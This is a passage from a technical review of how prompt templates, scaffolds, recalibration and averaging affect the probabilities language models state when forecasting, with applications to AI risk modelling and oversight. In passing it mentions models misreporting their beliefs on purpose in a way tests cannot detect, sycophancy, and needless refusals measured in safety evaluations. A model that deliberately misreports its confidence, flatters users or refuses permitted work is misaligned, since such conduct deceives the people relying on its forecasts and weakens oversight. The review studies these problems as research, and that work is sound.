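A second test of the same idea had the opposite result. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, had Gemini 3 Flash rate from 0 to 10 how typical each batch of search results would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it weren't. A program then used the ratio of the two ratings to update the probability. On 80 questions, the Brier score (lower is better) was about 0.136 with the starting probabilities alone, 0.117 with the best version of this method, and 0.088 when the language model revised its own probability after each search.

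The best version had to discount the evidence heavily by raising every ratio to the power 0.35, so a ratio of 8 counted as about 2. Murphy chose that power on the same 80 questions, which if anything makes the method look better than it is. Asking the model directly for the ratio did even worse, because its answers were inflated and often pointed in the wrong direction.

Different baselines probably explain much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues compared explicit updating with a single call that read all the evidence at the end, while Murphy compared it with a model that reconsidered its forecast at every step. LEAP also judges documents separately and removes repeated sources, whereas Murphy's ratings covered whole batches of search results. Explicit updating may therefore improve forecasts only when the model would otherwise read the evidence poorly.

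### Scaffolds for current models

No one seems to have rerun the 38 prompts on models from 2026, so we don't know whether the Bayesian Reasoning prompt still makes forecasts worse. It may not, since a reasoning model's errors on Jhang's Bayes problems were already close to zero. The most similar recent tests used scaffolds with agents that search for evidence. Their results support the 2025 finding that no scaffold helps every model, but some of the gains are too large to call negligible.

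In Murphy's own system, for example, the agent updates a short record after each search with a probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. Murphy ran the agent with and without this record on the same ForecastBench questions, and averaged five runs for each. For questions from prediction markets, the prompt included the current market price. The Brier scores on those questions, converted from Murphy's index, were roughly as follows.

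| Model | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.038 | 0.041 |

The gains for the two Gemini models are statistically clear, but the small loss for GPT-5.4 could be due to chance. On questions about economic and other data series, the record made little difference to the Gemini models.

Without the record, all three models did worse than the market price in their prompt, which alone would have scored about 0.034. Keeping a record also cut the Gemini models' typical spread between runs on the same market question from about 10 percentage points to 3, but GPT-5.4's spread rose slightly. Perhaps the record stopped the Gemini models from drifting away from a good starting estimate during a long search. Murphy also suggests that it may have led to better search queries, and this experiment can't separate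 that effect from better judgment.

A broader comparison found that a similar scaffold did not consistently improve accuracy. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models forecast 230 events at several dates each, with or without a notebook that carried their assessment, evidence and open questions from one date to the next. The notebook cut the cost of research by a median of 24%, but improved the Brier score for only six of the 12 models. Access to research tools improved the score for all 12.

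Splitting a question into parts also seems to work better when combined with research. In the 2024 test, a prompt that told models to estimate the chances of key events and combine them had no significant effect (+0.007). *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes a version with research, in which an agent wrote three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast each subquestion. Gemini 3 Pro then used all of this to make the final forecast. Its Brier score fell from 0.141 without the subquestions to 0.132 with them, and was lower with them in 94.4% of resampled question sets.

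That falls just short of the usual standard of evidence. The subquestions also added research done two days after the original research. The gain was entirely in calibration: reliability (where lower is better) improved from 0.026 to 0.008, while resolution fell slightly, from 0.091 to 0.083. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) similarly found that prompting modestly improved calibration but hurt discrimination when models judged hypotheses as evidence accumulated. If a scaffold improves only calibration, a correction fitted on past forecasts might do the same at much lower cost.

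## Can a distorted probability be corrected afterwards?

A program can correct a model's stated probability after the model replies, if past forecasts and outcomes show how its probabilities tend to be wrong. This recalibration can repair less of the distortion if forecasts that would otherwise have differed were given the same probability.

Suppose the first column below shows the six estimates a model would report if the template had no effect. One template pulls them towards 50%, so that the odds become their square root. For example, 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 67% (2 to 1). Another template leads the model to write only 10% or 90%.

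| Best estimate | Compressed | Compressed, then corrected | Merged | Merged, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 20% | 5.9% | 10% | 12% |
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 33.3% | 20% | 10% | 12% |
| 80% | 66.7% | 80% | 90% | 88% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| 94.1% | 80% | 94.1% | 90% | 88% |

Squaring the odds undoes the compression completely, but the merged forecasts stay merged. At best, the correction can move the three forecasts at 10% to 12%, the average of their estimates. It removes all of the 0.020 that compression added to the expected Brier score, but hardly any of the 0.004 that merging added.

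In practice, corrections recover less than this, because spreading forecasts back out also enlarges their errors. If the model rounds the compressed 66.7% to 65%, squaring the odds gives 77.5% instead of 80%, so the error grows from 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points.

### Platt scaling

The most common correction is Platt scaling, which fits a curve with two parameters:

corrected probability = σ(a × logit(p) + b).

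Here logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds, and σ turns log odds back into a probability. The formula raises the stated odds to the power a and multiplies the result by e^b. An a above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, an a between 0 and 1 pulls them towards it, and b raises or lowers all of them. The compression example needs a = 2 and b = 0. In practice, a program picks the values of a and b that minimize log loss on past forecasts. Log loss is the average of −ln(the probability given to what happened). Temperature scaling is the same method with b fixed at 0. If a is positive, the forecasts stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change.

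Temperature scaling expects log odds or similar raw scores, so stated probabilities must be converted first, a step that is easy to forget. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) showed that without the conversion, a stated 99% in a two-class task becomes 73% before any fitting. As a result, the procedure chose a temperature that sharpened the numbers on film reviews, even though the model was overconfident and its probabilities needed softening. With the conversion, temperature scaling lowered ECE for all three models on all three datasets when the models answered at temperature 0.

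*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* tested Platt scaling on real forecasts. It fitted the curve on 1,917 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket and applied it to 1,614 questions that resolved later. Its version uses the stated probability instead of the log odds, which changes the shape of the curve but preserves the order of the probabilities. These are the results for the open model Qwen2.5-72B.

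| Method | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.174 | 0.144 | 0.655 |
| Average of ten calls | 0.165 | 0.138 | 0.676 |
| Platt scaling | 0.138 | 0.049 | 0.655 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.133 | 0.035 | 0.683 |

Much of the improvement from Platt scaling must have come from adjusting the forecasts to how rarely the events happened. Of the test events, 83% didn't happen, so forecasting 17% for every question would have given a Brier score of 0.141. The model's own forecasts scored worse than that, and the corrected ones only slightly better. Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts were more informative, and Platt scaling lowered their Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129.

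The study's own method, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, is a language model with 1 billion parameters that takes the question and the stated probability as input. It outputs a mixture of five beta distributions (flexible curves between 0 and 1) over the event's probability, and the mean of this mixture is the corrected forecast. It was trained on outcomes and on the spread of human forecasts for each question.

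The calibrator reads the question, so it can give two events different probabilities even if the original model wrote 90% for both, which is why AUROC rose. But the calibrator supplies the information that distinguishes the events, rather than recovering what the original model lost. When it read only the question, without a stated probability, its AUROC was 0.650, almost the same as the far larger Qwen model's.

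### Corrections that stop working

A fitted curve describes one model answering one kind of question under one template. If someone applies the curve from the compression example to a template that doesn't compress, an accurate 80% becomes 94%. This adds 0.020 to the expected Brier score, slightly more than the compression would have added.

The direction of the error differs between systems. The models in the Beta-Bernoulli study were overconfident, while *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes models that hedge. In one example, OpenAI's o3 arrived at 98% for a swimming record surviving another month, then lowered this to 97% to allow for unlikely surprises. Pushing forecasts away from 50% helps when models hedge but does harm when they are overconfident. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried this by multiplying the log-odds by √3, a value from earlier work that turns 70% into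 81%. The Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of a changed template in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They used small open models and internal uncertainty scores, not stated probabilities. On past multiple-choice questions, they chose a confidence cut-off meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 10%. The error rate stayed below that limit, at 7.8%, when they made the prompt's wording more formal, but it was 20.3% when they switched to a template that asked for reasoning. Choosing a new cut-off under that template brought it down to 6.7%.

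A correction can also fail on new questions. When the Beta-Bernoulli study applied its curves to 3,208 questions from a third platform, Kalshi, Platt scaling raised Qwen3-32B's ECE from 0.097 to 0.148 and its Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251. A different mix of outcomes may explain this, since a curve that mainly lowers forecasts makes them worse where more events happen. Murphy allows for such differences by fitting one shared curve plus a separate offset for each source of questions, with a penalty that keeps the offsets small. Murphy also warns that the estimated benefit may be too high, because forecasts of the same event on other dates could remain in the data used for fitting.

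Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, measured how often a correction fitted on one task does harm when applied to another. They had 13 mostly small models state the probability that another model's answer was correct, on eight kinds of task from mathematics to summarization. Platt scaling fitted on a different task did harm in 34% of transfers, while temperature scaling fitted on just 16 answers from the new task did harm in 9%. Rewording the confidence prompt without changing its meaning did not change these conclusions. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee a good correction for a new task unless it has some outcomes from that task.

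Refitting the correction curve works only if the new template keeps the forecasts in roughly the same order. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models' stated confidence stayed more closely correlated after a change to the scale or a few words of the prompt than after a switch to verbal expressions of confidence. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less stable, especially when they had to choose an expression from a list. Refitting is therefore more likely to work after a change of scale than after a switch from numbers to words.

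Changing the template can sometimes have the same effect as correcting the probabilities afterwards. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), a small Gemma 4 model judged whether one variable directly causes another. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on three datasets but didn't consistently raise AUROC. Fitting a correction curve that preserves the ranking of the probabilities can also lower ECE, but it can't raise AUROC.

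### What averaging removes

If a model's answers vary from call to call, averaging several calls reduces the variation but leaves any bias they share. For n independent calls,

expected squared error = bias² + variance ÷ n.

Suppose the best estimate is 20%, but the template raises the model's answers to 30% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between calls. The expected squared error is 0.020 for one call and 0.011 for the average of ten. Averaging more calls can't bring it below 0.010, because they all share the 10-point bias. Recalibration could remove the bias if the template affects other forecasts in a similar way.

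The results for Qwen2.5-72B fit this pattern. Averaging ten calls hardly changed ECE but raised AUROC, while Platt scaling cut ECE and couldn't change AUROC. Averaging helped Qwen3-32B more, lowering its Brier score from 0.158 to 0.143 and raising its AUROC from 0.661 to 0.700. The two methods correct different errors, so it makes sense to average first and then fit a curve to the averages.

When several probabilities are averaged, each call should include its own reasoning. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, sampled several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then sampled several probabilities after each one. With Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, the reasoning accounted for about half of the variance in the final number. If the share is half, averaging ten numbers drawn after a single piece of reasoning removes 45% of the variance, while averaging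 ten complete runs removes 90%. Separate runs are also more independent than several candidate probabilities within one answer.

Averaging over paraphrased prompts can reduce a bias that varies with the wording, but it can't remove one that all the wordings share. If every paraphrase contains the same example value of 0.65, the average will still reflect any pull towards 0.65.

### Recovering finer distinctions

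Forecasts that give the same round number as their final answer may still differ elsewhere, such as in repeated calls or in the token probabilities. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) compared several ways of recovering these differences, using 25 usable combinations of nine models and three sets of yes-or-no questions. They first converted each confidence into a probability of one fixed answer, so a "no" with 95% confidence became a 5% chance of "yes". Skipping this step can make a model's confidence look much less reliable than it is.

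In the methods with ten calls, the model answered either ten different subquestions or ten paraphrases of the main question. A logistic regression, fitted on questions with known answers, then weighted and combined the ten numbers.

| Method | Calls | Distinct confidence levels | Better ranking than one stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence | 1 | 6 (median) | – |
| Token probabilities of "yes" and "no" | 1 | 24 to 91 | Slightly, in the two models tested |
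| Ten subquestions, learned weights | 10 | 228 (median) | In 4 of 25 combinations |
| Ten paraphrases, learned weights | 10 | – | In 9 of 25 combinations |

A median of 58% of the questions shared the most common confidence level when the model stated a single confidence, compared with 3% when ten subquestions were used. But the extra levels rarely improved the ranking of answers. Ten calls helped mostly where the model was weak, as with Llama 3.1 8B on a test of logical entailment, and often made the ranking worse for models that were right more than 90% of the time. A strong model's coarse numbers already seem to order its answers well, and the learned weights can disturb that order.

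Plain averages did worse than learned weights. On the entailment test, averaging the answers to the ten subquestions brought the ranking down to about chance level. Sun and colleagues explain that the signals cancelled out because a high number supported the main answer on some subquestions and counted against it on others. Reversing the numbers on the second group of subquestions before averaging recovered only part of the loss.

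Asking the model for more decimals doesn't help either. When Sun and colleagues requested three decimal places, the extra digits were noise, and the ranking got worse in all six combinations they tried.

#### Weighting candidate numbers

Averaging the possible answers, weighted by their token probabilities, can separate merged forecasts with less computation. Suppose a model writes 1% for two different risks. For the first, the token probabilities were 0.9 for "1%" and 0.1 for "2%", so the weighted average is 1.1%. For the second, they were 0.6 for "1%", 0.3 for "2%" and 0.1 for "5%", so the average is 1.7%.

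Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, used this average and measured uncertainty by the weighted standard deviation of the candidates. Their system scored 0.186 on 72 forecasts, compared with 0.236 for plain GPT-4o. It also searched for news and applied a fitted correction, so the weighting may have contributed little to the gain.

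The weights also carry over any distortion from the template, and a written rationale can make them too extreme. In the Beta-Bernoulli study, after Qwen2.5-72B had written a rationale, the token probability of "Yes" scored worse than the stated probability (0.261 against 0.174). Its AUROC was only slightly lower (0.633 against 0.655), so most of the loss was in calibration, which a fitted curve might correct. Many commercial interfaces don't provide token probabilities, and Sun and colleagues could get them for only two of their nine models.

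#### Reading internal states

With an open model, researchers can look for the distribution inside the network before the model writes anything. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, trained small networks, called probes, on the internal activations of Llama 2 7B as it read a series of numbers. The probes predicted what the model would output next if sampled 100 times. For series between −1 and 1, they predicted the mean of those samples with a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average of the series. They also tracked how widely the samples spread.

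The probes could replace a hundred calls with a single pass through the network, but they wouldn't remove a distortion, because they learn to predict the model's own answers, including any effect the prompt has on them. Predicting the next value in a series is also quite different from judging whether a bill will pass.

### Is the stated probability what the model believes?

All of these corrections assume that the stated number measures something. One way to test that assumption is to check whether the model's decisions agree with the number.

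Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave patient descriptions from four medical tasks to four model configurations. Each configuration stated the probability of a condition in one call and either diagnosed the patient or deferred in a separate call. If the stated probability contains all the model's information relevant to the decision, someone who knows the probability shouldn't be able to predict the true diagnosis better by also seeing the decision.

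Adding the model's decision to its stated probability improved predictions of the diagnosis in all 16 combinations of model and task, so the decisions reflected information that the stated probabilities left out. The improvement was small for the stronger models. Prediction error fell by an average of 5% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't fix the problem, as we would expect, because a recalibration curve can't add information that the stated probability lacks.

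Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a model changes its answer when the prompt says it will be scored by squared error. This rule rewards honest reporting, so a model that already reports its best estimate should give the same answer.

| Model | Typical change after naming the rule | Standard deviation between repeated calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 7.0 points | 8.9 points |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 10.8 points | 11.0 points |
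| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.5 points | 9.1 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21.8 points | 9.7 points |

Only Llama clearly responded to the description of the rule. The GPT-5 changes are smaller than independent repeats should produce, so the two columns may not be fully comparable. Both prompts contained the same example answer, 0.50 for each outcome, so the experiment can't show whether that example pulled the answers towards 50%.

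Smolin and Wilder asked more broadly whether a single hidden number for each case can explain all of a model's answers. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts, three about probabilities and 13 about decisions. They inferred the hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

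This worked well for the most capable models, ranking their answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. For the best of them, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less predictable, and their decisions depended on the framing. "Act if the chance is above 33%", "a missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm" and a bet at 2 to 1 all imply the same cut-off, but weaker models often needed a higher probability to bet. GPT-5.6 Terra came much closer to using the same cut-off in all three framings.

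The two studies, which share an author, both found that a strong model's stated probability is a good but incomplete summary of what drives its decisions. The number can still be wrong, since a model can act consistently on a mistaken belief. Yamin and colleagues add that their tests couldn't detect a sophisticated model that misreports on purpose.

Recalibration produces a better forecast, but not a better report of the model's belief. Suppose a model states 90% and a well-fitted recalibration curve turns this into 75%. Someone who wants to know whether the event will happen should use the 75%. But if the model has instructions to act whenever the chance is above 80%, the uncorrected 90% better predicts what it will do.

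## How should probabilities be elicited for oversight and policy?

The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models asks developers to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that the code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on them. Expert panels can take months to produce such estimates, so risk analysts have started asking language models for them.

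Recent forecasting results make this look reasonable. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the best specialized AI forecasters score 68.8 on ForecastBench's index, while superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, score 68.9. Perfect foresight scores 100 on this index, and answering 50% to every question scores 50. But the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

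### Language models as simulated experts

The most detailed public example is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization SaferAI, which models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. Nine human experts estimated these values for one kind of ransomware attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different security specialists, estimated them for all nine.

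A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), includes the prompt. The prompt tells the model that it has been overconfident in the past and asks it not to use only round numbers. The model then analyzes the task, sets the lowest and highest plausible success rates, weighs the arguments, checks its estimate against a baseline and settles on an answer. Finally, it fills in "Final probability: 0.XX", a minimum, a maximum and its confidence in that range.

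Some of these choices fit the evidence well: the model reasons before it writes the number, and the template has a placeholder instead of an example value. It is less certain that discouraging round numbers helps, since it didn't in the test of 38 forecasting prompts, and the minimum and maximum could act as anchors for the final estimate. The validation tests the paper describes vary the task, the attacker and the defender, but not the template.

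On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying two quantities that are each 70% lower makes the total 91% lower, which may explain why the human and simulated experts sometimes differed more than tenfold on how much AI raises the total risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) similarly found that five models rated cybersecurity risks lower than senior human experts did.

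Asking for a range can change the estimated risk even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities without a natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues fit a curve whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

Suppose the most likely number of attackers is 10 and the curve runs from 5 to 60, giving a mean of 17.5. If a model keeps 10 as its best guess but gives a range that produces a curve from 5 to 15, the mean drops to 10 and the estimated risk falls by 43%. Something like this seems to have happened in two of the nine scenarios, where the estimated risk was lower with current AI than without it. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's ranges, which were narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ranges, and partly to Claude expecting current AI tools to hinder the attackers.

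#### A question with two readings

In the Delphi method, experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and then revise. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used language models as both the experts and the mediator who writes the summary. Each expert replied in JSON with an estimate and a rationale.

Lorenz and Fritz found encouraging results where they could check them. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 predicted how often AI agents succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks with average errors between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. On the chance that criminals could develop malware with AI help, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one human panel by 5.0 points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

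Lorenz and Fritz also repeated Murray and colleagues' ransomware study, and found a large gap between the simulated and human experts on one question. The information sheet gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, and the experts had to estimate the average ransom. In each model panel, four of the five simulated experts started from the product of the two numbers, $165,000, while the human experts started from $550,000. With wording that made the amount conditional on payment, all of the simulated experts started within 6% of the human figure.

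The second round had made the problem worse. One simulated expert in the Claude panel had read the original question as intended and answered $575,000. After a summary described one estimate as notably higher than the rest, the expert cut its answer to $275,000.

#### A system in use

Investors already use model forecasts of mergers. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that supports analysts and portfolio managers. Its template has fixed slots for three outcomes: the deal closes as announced, a higher bid replaces it, or it fails without a higher bid. On 404 large deals, the system had a class-balanced Brier score of 0.151. Probabilities derived from share prices scored 0.199, and general-purpose models given the same documents scored between 0.201 and 0.259.

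Only about 3% of these deals attracted a higher bid. If the three slots pulled forecasts a fifth of the way towards an even three-way split, a correct forecast of 3% would become about 9%. Jajal and colleagues trained their model on past deals, which may have removed any such pull, but they didn't test this by varying the slots. Governments seem to have published little about their own forecasting pilots.

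### Small errors in small probabilities

If the true probability of an event is 3%, reporting 10% makes the odds about 3.6 times too high but adds only 0.0049 to the expected Brier score, about half as much as reporting 60% when the true probability is 70%. Log loss penalizes the error in the rare risk more heavily (0.037 against 0.022), so it is a useful second score. But a single 0% for an event that happens makes the log loss infinite, so evaluators need to set a minimum probability in advance.

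Class-balanced scores, like the one for the merger system, are less suitable for choosing a template. They give the events that happened and those that didn't the same total weight. This helps investors see which forecaster is better at spotting failures, but it no longer rewards honest probabilities. If 14% of deals fail, a forecaster gets the best expected score on a deal with a 14% risk by reporting 50%. Jajal and colleagues also report the ordinary score, which doesn't have this problem.

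Errors grow when a risk model multiplies probabilities. Suppose an attack has four independent steps, each with a 2% chance of success. The chance that all four succeed is 0.16 in a million. If the template raises each estimate to 5%, the result is 6.25 in a million, about 39 times as high. Smaller errors also compound. In a chain of six steps, estimates that are each 6% too high make the product 42% too high. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but a risk model usually uses the same template for every step, so the template can bias all the estimates in the same direction.

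#### Rounding across a threshold

The risks that concern policymakers are often smaller than one step on a common response scale. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% when they assumed that language models gain certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Here is how those two numbers would look in different formats.

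| Format of the answer | 0.3% becomes | 1.5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage with one decimal | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Whole percentage, or "0.XX" | 0% | 1% or 2% |
| Whole number from 0 to 20 | 0% | 0% |

The 0 to 20 scale doesn't show the fivefold increase at all. Whole percentages show the increase, but not whether the risk started at 0.4% or 0.004%. SaferAI's "0.XX" format is fine for an attack step that succeeds a quarter of the time, but it would be a poor choice for epidemics.

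Rounding can also trigger action. On the 0 to 20 scale, an estimate of 4% becomes 5%, which sends the case to review if the policy requires one at 5%. An estimate of 2% becomes 0%, so the record no longer shows any risk.

The wording of a forecast also matters when another model uses it to give advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights, stating the same probability either as a chance of success or as a chance of not succeeding. The recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases. Nearly all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.6% of cases flipped between yes and no. In a follow-up test, putting the probabilities in a standard form cut the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%.

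### Formats and scaffolds in safety evaluations

Oversight also depends on tests of how models behave, and the format of these tests affects the results. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. The models answered directly or inside one of three scaffolds. In this study, a scaffold is a program that organizes a model's work, for example by splitting a task among several calls to the model, rather than a set of instructions in the prompt.

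In a separate experiment on identical questions, replacing multiple choice with open-ended answers raised the safety score by 19.6 percentage points for sycophancy and 4.8 for bias. Some of the increase may come from the scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras therefore treats the gap as a difference in measurement, not in how safe the models are.

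Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points (interval 6.4 to 8.1). Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls and combines the answers. In doing so, it usually dropped the multiple-choice options. In a sample of 150 inputs to the splitting step, 75 contained the options, but in the next step, at most five inputs at any position contained them.

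The average also hides opposite effects on different models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Scoring the answers with a simple keyword check for refusals, instead of a model as judge, would also have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

These scores measure behavior, so their sizes don't carry over to stated probabilities. But forecasting agents could fail in the same way. An agent that splits up a question might drop the event's definition or the list of outcomes before the call that estimates the probability. Tests of a template should therefore run on the complete system that will produce the forecasts.

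### A template audit

An organization that relies on model forecasts can check how much its template affects them by changing one part of the template at a time while keeping the model, questions and background material fixed.

| Part of the template | Versions to compare |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The usual template, repeated |
| Scale | 0 to 100 with decimals; 0 to 1 with decimals; the 0 to 20 scale |
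| Example value | A placeholder; 0.11; 0.89 |
| Slot order | Original; reversed; random |
| Number of slots | Two lists that mention the same facts but give the event a different share of the slots |

The repeated runs show how much answers vary without any change. If each version's forecast is the average of k calls, then for a single question

variance between versions = variance due to the template + variance between calls ÷ k.

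Suppose an audit averages four calls for each version of the template. The averages have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across versions, and single calls with the same version have a standard deviation of 8. The variance due to the template is then 25 − 64 ÷ 4 = 9, so its standard deviation is 3 points. Without this correction, the audit would attribute all 5 points to the template. For rare risks, log odds are better for this calculation, because a shift from 1% to 3% matters more than one from 50% to 52%.

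*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar procedure for models that label business documents. The procedure varies the prompts and models and takes repeated samples, because the paper found that minor choices could change results by 12 to 85 percentage points. The paper also warns that researchers could keep trying prompts until they get the result they want, so an auditor should fix the versions and the scoring rule before seeing any answers.

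#### How many questions are enough?

As with example values, harm to accuracy takes far more questions to detect than a shift in the forecasts. For a comparison on the same questions, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s ÷ d)²,

where d is the average difference to detect and s is the standard deviation of the differences between questions.

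If the Brier scores from two templates differ by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15, an audit needs 7.84 × 225, or about 1,760, questions to detect the difference reliably. The 0.15 is an assumption, so a pilot should measure it first. Comparing four altered templates with the usual one requires a stricter test for each comparison, which raises the number to about 2,500. Related questions raise it further, because one unexpected event can determine the outcomes of many of them. With 404 independent questions, the number of deals in the merger test, the audit could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.02.

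When the two templates give similar forecasts, the standard deviation and the harm both tend to be smaller. For events with a true chance of 50%, a template that moves every forecast from 50% by δ adds δ² to the expected Brier score, and the standard deviation of the score differences is δ. The audit needs 7.84 ÷ δ² questions to detect this harm, which is 784 for a shift of 10 percentage points and 3,136 for a shift of 5. Detecting the 5-point shift itself takes about 31 questions if the shift varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points.

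Many policy questions never get a usable outcome. For example, a few years without an epidemic are not enough to score an estimate of its yearly risk. The auditor can still run the invariance test on those questions, and test accuracy on similar questions that have resolved. The auditor should also remove some information and see whether the estimates change. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates on one benchmark fell from 0.97 to −0.22, so the estimates depended on that information.

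### A default protocol

A reasonable starting prompt states the event, the deadline and any conditions, then asks the model to consider how often similar events have happened. It lets the model reason freely and asks it to finish with "Probability: NN%", where NN is a number from 0 to 100 with as many decimals as needed. The table gives the reasons for this prompt and the rest of the procedure.

| Choice | Main evidence | Basis |
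|---|---|---|
| Say exactly what the number refers to | A clearer question more than tripled the models' ransom estimates | Measured, in one case |
| Ask for a percentage and allow decimals | Unfamiliar scales increased errors on probability puzzles; nobody has tested decimals for rare risks | Partly measured |
| Use a placeholder, not an example value | Irrelevant numbers move some models, but nobody has varied the example in a forecasting template | Judgment |
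| Ask about the event directly, without a list of scenarios | Lists flatten people's probabilities; the effect on models is unknown | Judgment |
| Let the model reason first and apply any strict format afterwards | This restored accuracy in small open models on problems with known answers | Partly measured |
| Mention base rates, but don't prescribe a series of updates | The updating prompt made forecasts worse; the base-rate prompt did no harm | Measured, on models from 2024 |
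| Ask for one estimate, not a weighted list | Weighted lists doubled the error on Bayes problems, with less effect on strong models | Measured, on puzzles |
| Average complete runs from at least two models | Averaging runs improved forecasts; the choice of model matters more than the persona | Measured, except for the numbers of runs and models |
| Recalibrate only with outcomes from the same template | Fitted corrections can do harm on new tasks and questions | Measured for new tasks; partly for new templates |

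The advice to use several models comes partly from Lorenz and Fritz. In their ransomware test, estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points per question between personas on one model, and by 4.8 between models given the same persona. After the second round, the gap between personas was only 0.5 points, while the gap between models was still 4.4. Five personas on one model can therefore appear to agree much more than five separate experts would. The disagreement before any discussion is a better guide to uncertainty than the disagreement afterward.

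Analysts need to decide in advance how to combine runs when forecasting rare risks. If three runs give 1%, 1% and 10%, the mean is 4% and the median is 1%, so only the mean would exceed a 2% threshold. The mean is right if each run is an equally credible estimate, but the median is safer if the model misread the question in the 10% run. Reading the reasoning from that run may show which is more likely.

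A model may copy a colleague's estimate or a market price if the prompt presents it as fact. A cautious approach is to get a forecast first without the outside estimate and then with it, and report both. Market prices improved forecasts in Prophet Arena, so leaving them out would waste information. The two-step order is a judgment that no experiment here has tested.

Anyone who publishes or acts on such a forecast should record:

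- the full prompt, the model version, the date, the settings and any software around the model
- the number of calls, the unusable replies, and the rules for reading and combining the numbers
- the original probability beside any corrected one, with a description of the data behind the correction
- the spread between repeated runs, between templates and between models, as three separate figures
- the chance that the event happens and the chance that it doesn't, in the same sentence
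- whether any version of the template puts the forecast on the other side of an action threshold

If the last check finds a disagreement, the forecast can't settle the decision by itself, and people should look at the evidence and decide. They should do the same whenever somebody must answer for the outcome. Camuffo and colleagues make a similar exception for high-stakes assessments of individuals, where they would use a model's labels only as advice under strict human oversight.
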